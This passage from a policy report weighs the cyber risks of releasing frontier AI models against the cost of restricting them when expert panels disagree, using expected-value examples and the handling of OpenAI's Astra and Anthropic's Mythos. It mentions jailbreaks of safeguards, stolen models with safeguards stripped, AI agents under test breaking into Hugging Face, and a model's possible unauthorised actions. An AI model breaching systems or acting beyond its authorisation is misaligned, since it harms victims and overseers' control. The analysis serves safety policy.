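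Now suppose half of the panel expects releasing the system to cost $0.2 billion and the other half expects $8 billion. If each half is equally likely to be right, releasing it costs $4.1 billion on average, while restricting it costs $1 billion. The developer should restrict it, although this costs $0.8 billion more than releasing it if the lower estimate is right.

Disagreement among experts affects the decision only when their estimates fall on both sides of the cost of restriction, so a wider disagreement isn't always more important. If the two halves expected $2 billion and $80 billion, the gap in dollars would be ten times as large, but both halves would favour restriction. Even if disagreement does widen with capability, it may affect the decision only for systems of intermediate capability, because every estimate may be below the cost of restriction for a weak system and above it for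 a very strong one.

### What is it worth to find out who is right?

In the example with estimates of $0.2 billion and $8 billion, a developer who could first learn which estimate was right would release the system if it was the lower one, at a cost of $0.2 billion, and restrict it if it was the higher one, at a cost of $1 billion. The average cost is $0.6 billion, which is $0.4 billion less than restricting without knowing. Economists call this saving the *expected value of perfect information*. It is the most the developer should pay for research into the question, including the cost of any delay.

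An imperfect study can be worth nothing if no result would change the developer's decision. Releasing the system is the better choice only if the chance that the higher estimate is right is below about 10%. Suppose a study identifies the correct half of the panel 80% of the time. If it supports the lower estimate, there is still a 20% chance of $8 billion in damage, and releasing would cost $1.76 billion on average. The developer would therefore restrict the system whatever the study found. A study that is right 95% of the time would be worth about $0.2 billion, because a result supporting the lower estimate would justify release.

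To justify release in this example, the evidence would have to favour the lower estimate by about nine to one. Waiting for real attacks rarely produces evidence that strong. For instance, a year without a $10 billion worm would favour the superforecasters' estimate in the worm survey over the experts' by only 1.4 to one.

The value of a delay also depends on what the experts disagree about. Tests on defended practice networks could narrow the inference gap within weeks, but no test of the system will show whether ransomware operators would trust more newcomers or whether a state would be willing to release a worm. If the experts disagree about those questions, the developer will have to decide without resolving them.

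### Two alternatives to open release

Of the three cyber studies, only the worm survey asked people to compare release policies. In its first wave, Halstead and Righetti asked 13 superforecasters and at most eight experts how two alternatives to open release would change the risk of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage. The questions assumed AI that lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write elite exploits.

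| Policy | What the public gets | What selected defenders get |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The model's files, without safeguards | The same |
| Safeguarded access | Use of the model on the developer's servers, with refusals and protection against jailbreaks | The same as the public |
| Head start for defenders | Safeguarded access for four months, then open release | Unrestricted use from the start |

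The selected defenders were Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted specialists who look for software flaws in return for rewards.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each alternative would reduce the risk compared with open release. But respondents disagreed a lot about how much, and some expected the reduction to be small. Halstead and Righetti found no clear consensus about which policy would work best.

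Respondents thought that safeguarded access would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals, since more skilled attackers could get round the protections. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for suspicious patterns of use, but respondents pointed out that malicious users are hard to tell apart from legitimate researchers. Many also worried that a sophisticated group would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits as a service. The lone hackers whom the safeguards had stopped could then buy them.

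Because of these objections, the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about which attackers the risk would come from matters more than it first appears. Suppose everyone agrees that AI adds $6 billion of expected damage, and that safeguards stop 90% of what lone hackers would do but nothing else. The safeguards prevent $4.3 billion of damage if lone hackers account for 80% of the total, but only $1.1 billion if they account for 20%. If the safeguards cost $2 billion, a developer would need to know which share is right.

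The survey's description of safeguarded access is also optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that five testers working full-time for a week can't find a jailbreak that works across a wide range of requests, although ten testers could find one in two months. AISI developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Second, the survey assumes that no freely downloadable model is meaningfully better than the best one available in August 2024. In effect, this assumes that every developer in the world restricts its strongest models. If only one developer restricted a model, that would prevent less damage, because attackers could wait for a downloadable model to catch up, which AISI estimated would take four to seven months.

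### Is four months long enough?

Many respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be enough, because defenders have a lot of software to protect and could find more flaws than they can quickly fix. Figures elsewhere in Halstead and Righetti's report suggest this doubt is reasonable. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for unknown flaws, found that software companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of updates to widely used software are now installed within two weeks to three months.

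Those times add up to 67 to 142 days before a flaw is fixed on most computers, even if defenders find it on the first day. The model would become public after four months, or about 122 days, so a flaw found after the first eight weeks would probably still be unfixed on many computers by then. AI could shorten the 52 days by helping to write the fixes, but Halstead and Righetti see less scope for it to get people to install them.

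Publishing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw was. According to Halstead and Righetti, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, and it produced working demonstrations of attacks on 18 of them. The first came 31 minutes after the fix was available. Attackers with a similar model could therefore exploit many newly fixed flaws on computers without the update.

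Some respondents objected more fundamentally that the open release at the end of the four months would cancel the benefit. The policy resembles *coordinated disclosure*, the established practice in which researchers tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it a few months later. That works because a single fix removes the flaw, whereas an AI model can keep finding new flaws after its release. A head start therefore protects only against flaws defenders have already found.

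Halstead and Righetti expect new releases to increase the risk from worms in the short term, within about two weeks to three months, unless someone gets updates installed faster. They find the longer-term effect unclear. Developers could use AI to test new software before selling it, but the benefit would begin only after 6 to 12 months, as people replaced their old software. A four-month head start would end before that benefit began.

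### Four ways to decide when experts disagree

A developer whose experts disagree could act on their average estimate, act on the most pessimistic one, or restrict any system that passes a capability threshold, however much harm the experts expect. It could also delay release while it gathers more evidence. The table applies the first three rules to four illustrative cases, assuming the system has passed the threshold in each.

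| Estimates of added damage | Cost of restriction | Average | Most pessimistic estimate | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half say $0.1 billion, half $0.3 billion | $1 billion | Release | Release | Restrict |
| Half say $0.2 billion, half $8 billion | $1 billion | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Half say $0.2 billion, half $8 billion | $5 billion | Release | Restrict | Restrict |
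| Eight say $0.2 billion, one says $8 billion | $1 billion | Restrict, narrowly | Restrict | Restrict |

Acting on the average keeps total costs lowest over many decisions, as long as the developer gives each estimate the right weight and no single loss is ruinous. But the result can depend on who is on the panel. In the last case, the average is $1.07 billion, just enough to justify restriction. If a tenth expert also estimated $0.2 billion, the average would fall to $0.98 billion and the decision would reverse. Using the median instead of the average would reverse it too.

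The case for acting on the most pessimistic estimate is strongest when a loss would be too large to recover from or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A hospital that loses its records is not helped by a developer's decisions being right on average. However, following the most pessimistic estimate lets one expert decide, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone with an extreme view. A developer that consulted more people would therefore restrict more systems, even if expert opinion as a whole had not changed.

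A developer could avoid this by acting on a fixed point in the pooled distribution, such as the amount of damage with a 5% chance of being exceeded. That figure doesn't automatically rise as the panel grows. But it relies on the experts' judgement of unlikely disasters, about which they have the least evidence.

With a capability threshold, the developer does not need to estimate harm at the time of release. It decides in advance which capabilities will trigger restrictions, then tests for them. This is quicker than convening a panel, and outsiders can check the results if the developer publishes enough detail. In the first case in the table, though, the threshold makes the developer spend $1 billion to prevent at most $0.3 billion of damage.

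Murray and colleagues criticise thresholds because a developer that uses them without measuring risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient. They also object that thresholds treat each capability separately, although the harm depends on how capabilities combine and on what attackers and victims do.

Using a threshold doesn't remove the experts' disagreement either, because someone has to decide where to set it, and that means assuming that systems below it do acceptable harm. A panel may be most useful for informing that choice before a system exists, when there is time to argue. The worm survey is an example. Halstead and Righetti argue that its results give developers an initial reason to test whether their systems help with elite exploits, and to consider safeguards if they do.

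### Delay, and decisions that can't be undone

Delaying a release to gather evidence works best if the developer restricts the system in the meantime. Suppose a three-month study would settle whether the added damage is $0.2 billion or $8 billion a year, and that damage and lost benefits build up evenly over the year. Restricting the system during the study and then acting on the result costs $0.70 billion on average, compared with about $1.48 billion for releasing it during the study and withdrawing it if the higher estimate proves right.

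A system can be withdrawn only if its developer controls access to it. In June 2026, Fable, Anthropic's public version of Mythos with strong cyber safeguards, was suspended for all users because of a US export-control directive. Nobody could have suspended a model whose files were already on thousands of computers. Halstead and Righetti note that a developer can fix a jailbreak in a model on its own servers and stop people using the old version, but can't easily unpublish a downloadable model.

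In the example, a developer that published the files before the study finished would face an average cost of $4.1 billion, because it could not undo the release if the higher estimate turned out to be right. A developer therefore has a reason to wait even when the average estimate slightly favours release. That reason is strongest when the panel is divided and better evidence is coming. It is much weaker if all the estimates are below the cost of restriction, or if nothing the developer could learn would change its mind.

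A fair comparison must include the benefits of open release. Defenders anywhere can use the model to find and fix flaws without asking for permission. More people can also study the model's weaknesses, which helps developers make later models safer, although the original stays available to attackers. Security specialists have long published tools that help both attackers and defenders, such as Metasploit, which tests whether known flaws can be exploited.

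A delay also loses value over time. Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers designing thresholds should mainly consider damage in the first 6 to 12 months after release, because attackers can switch to unrestricted models once those catch up. If so, restricting a model prevents perhaps a year of added damage. The developer should weigh that, rather than the damage the model could do over its whole life, against a year of lost benefits.

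### What defenders lose

The $1 billion cost of restriction in these examples includes harm to people who would have used the system to defend themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident. Safeguards had blocked defenders when delay was especially harmful.

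OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes what defenders have done with access to OpenAI's models. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, used them to identify four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have fixes available. CERT Polska, which responds to cyber attacks in Poland, used the models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes prevented attacks it had already observed.

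This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws the agencies would have found anyway. But it gives examples of attacks that restricted access could have left possible. The agencies are national ones that can easily prove who they are, while a small firm's only IT employee may find it much harder to pass vetting. Small firms were the victims in the scenario that SaferAI's nine experts considered.

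None of the panels estimated these losses, so their results cover only one side of the decision. A developer that weighed those results against a guess at the cost of restriction could make the wrong decision because the guess was off. In the table, raising that cost from $1 billion to $5 billion reverses the decision based on the average, with the experts' estimates of harm unchanged.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

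On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level using the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
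- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI based the announcement on internal evaluations and "expert assessments". It tightened security around Astra and paused internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, the company concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold.

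OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests of what the model can do. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

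Neither document cites an expert panel's estimate of how many attacks Astra would enable, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do. In the September document, the experts' role was to test the model. OpenAI concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but gives no figure for the risk with or without them.

OpenAI's approach combines three of the rules. It uses a capability threshold, it is pessimistic about whether the model has passed it, and it restricts work on the model while gathering evidence. That was sensible in August, because a false alarm would have caused some weeks of delay, whereas the company couldn't easily have undone a theft or misuse of the model. But "cannot rule out" is a weak standard if the developer doesn't say what evidence would rule the capability out. As models improve, there may be more and more dangers that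 a developer can't rule out, and it will need some estimate of harm to decide which deserve the most attention.

The public release followed on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could use the model for defensive work, such as checking code for security problems, but that it blocked the creation of exploits. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders.

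Daybreak has two tiers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for tasks such as finding unknown flaws and developing exploits. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in November the company launched a version of Astra for vulnerability research.

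OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would at first hinder defenders more than it ultimately intended. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk. We therefore can't tell from the refusal rate how much damage the safeguards prevent, or whether that justifies the trouble for defenders.

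Even a perfect estimate of AI's help to attackers would not have settled OpenAI's decision. The September document considers the danger of people misusing Astra and the danger of Astra itself taking unauthorised actions, but the expert panels considered only misuse.

### How Anthropic handled Mythos

Anthropic didn't release Mythos to the public. Halstead and Righetti report that the company first gave it to about 150 vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders, and released Fable to everyone else. They cite evidence from Anthropic that is again about capability. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in exploiting a set of flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

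Both companies' policies resemble the first four months of the survey's head start for defenders, but neither company announced an open release at the end, so the respondents' objection to that release doesn't directly apply. The respondents' other objections still apply, because attackers could steal a model or find a jailbreak, and another developer could publish a comparable model.

Anthropic's group of 150 organisations is much larger than the survey's four companies and three specialist groups. A larger group can protect more software, but it has more employees who could leak access. The survey can't show whether the added protection outweighs the added risk of leaks, because Halstead and Righetti asked about only one group of defenders.

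### What the estimates are good for

Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. For now, the figures are more useful for comparisons, though they hope developers will eventually use models like theirs when deciding whether to release a system.

For example, their models suggest that AI helps attackers more with getting into a network, running malicious code and disrupting the victim's systems than with the other 11 types of attack step they considered. A firm could decide to check its software updates and backups first on that basis, but it should not use the result to estimate how much safer those checks would make it, since the size of the effect varied a lot within each type of step and simulated experts produced most of the estimates.

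Published numbers also let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one expects 12 new criminal groups and the other expects 200. Once they notice, they can look for evidence about criminal groups instead of arguing about AI in general.

Nuclear safety gives some reason to think that disputed risk estimates can be improved. The US regulator's first major study of this kind, from 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the regulator withdrew part of its support four years later. But the study had stated its assumptions, so critics could correct them one by one, and the method later became central to regulation. AI researchers may find this harder because attackers hide their failures and change their methods when defences improve, whereas nuclear engineers can collect data on how often pumps and valves fail.

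Rough estimates can still support a decision if the decision is the same across their whole range. The worm survey's central estimates of the damage AI would add range from about $1 billion a year (the risk model's lowest result) to $52 billion (the experts' direct estimates). Suppose a policy would prevent half of that damage. Its benefit would exceed its cost under every estimate if it cost less than $0.5 billion a year, and under none if it cost more than $26 billion. Between those figures, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and a developer should say which one it relied on and why.
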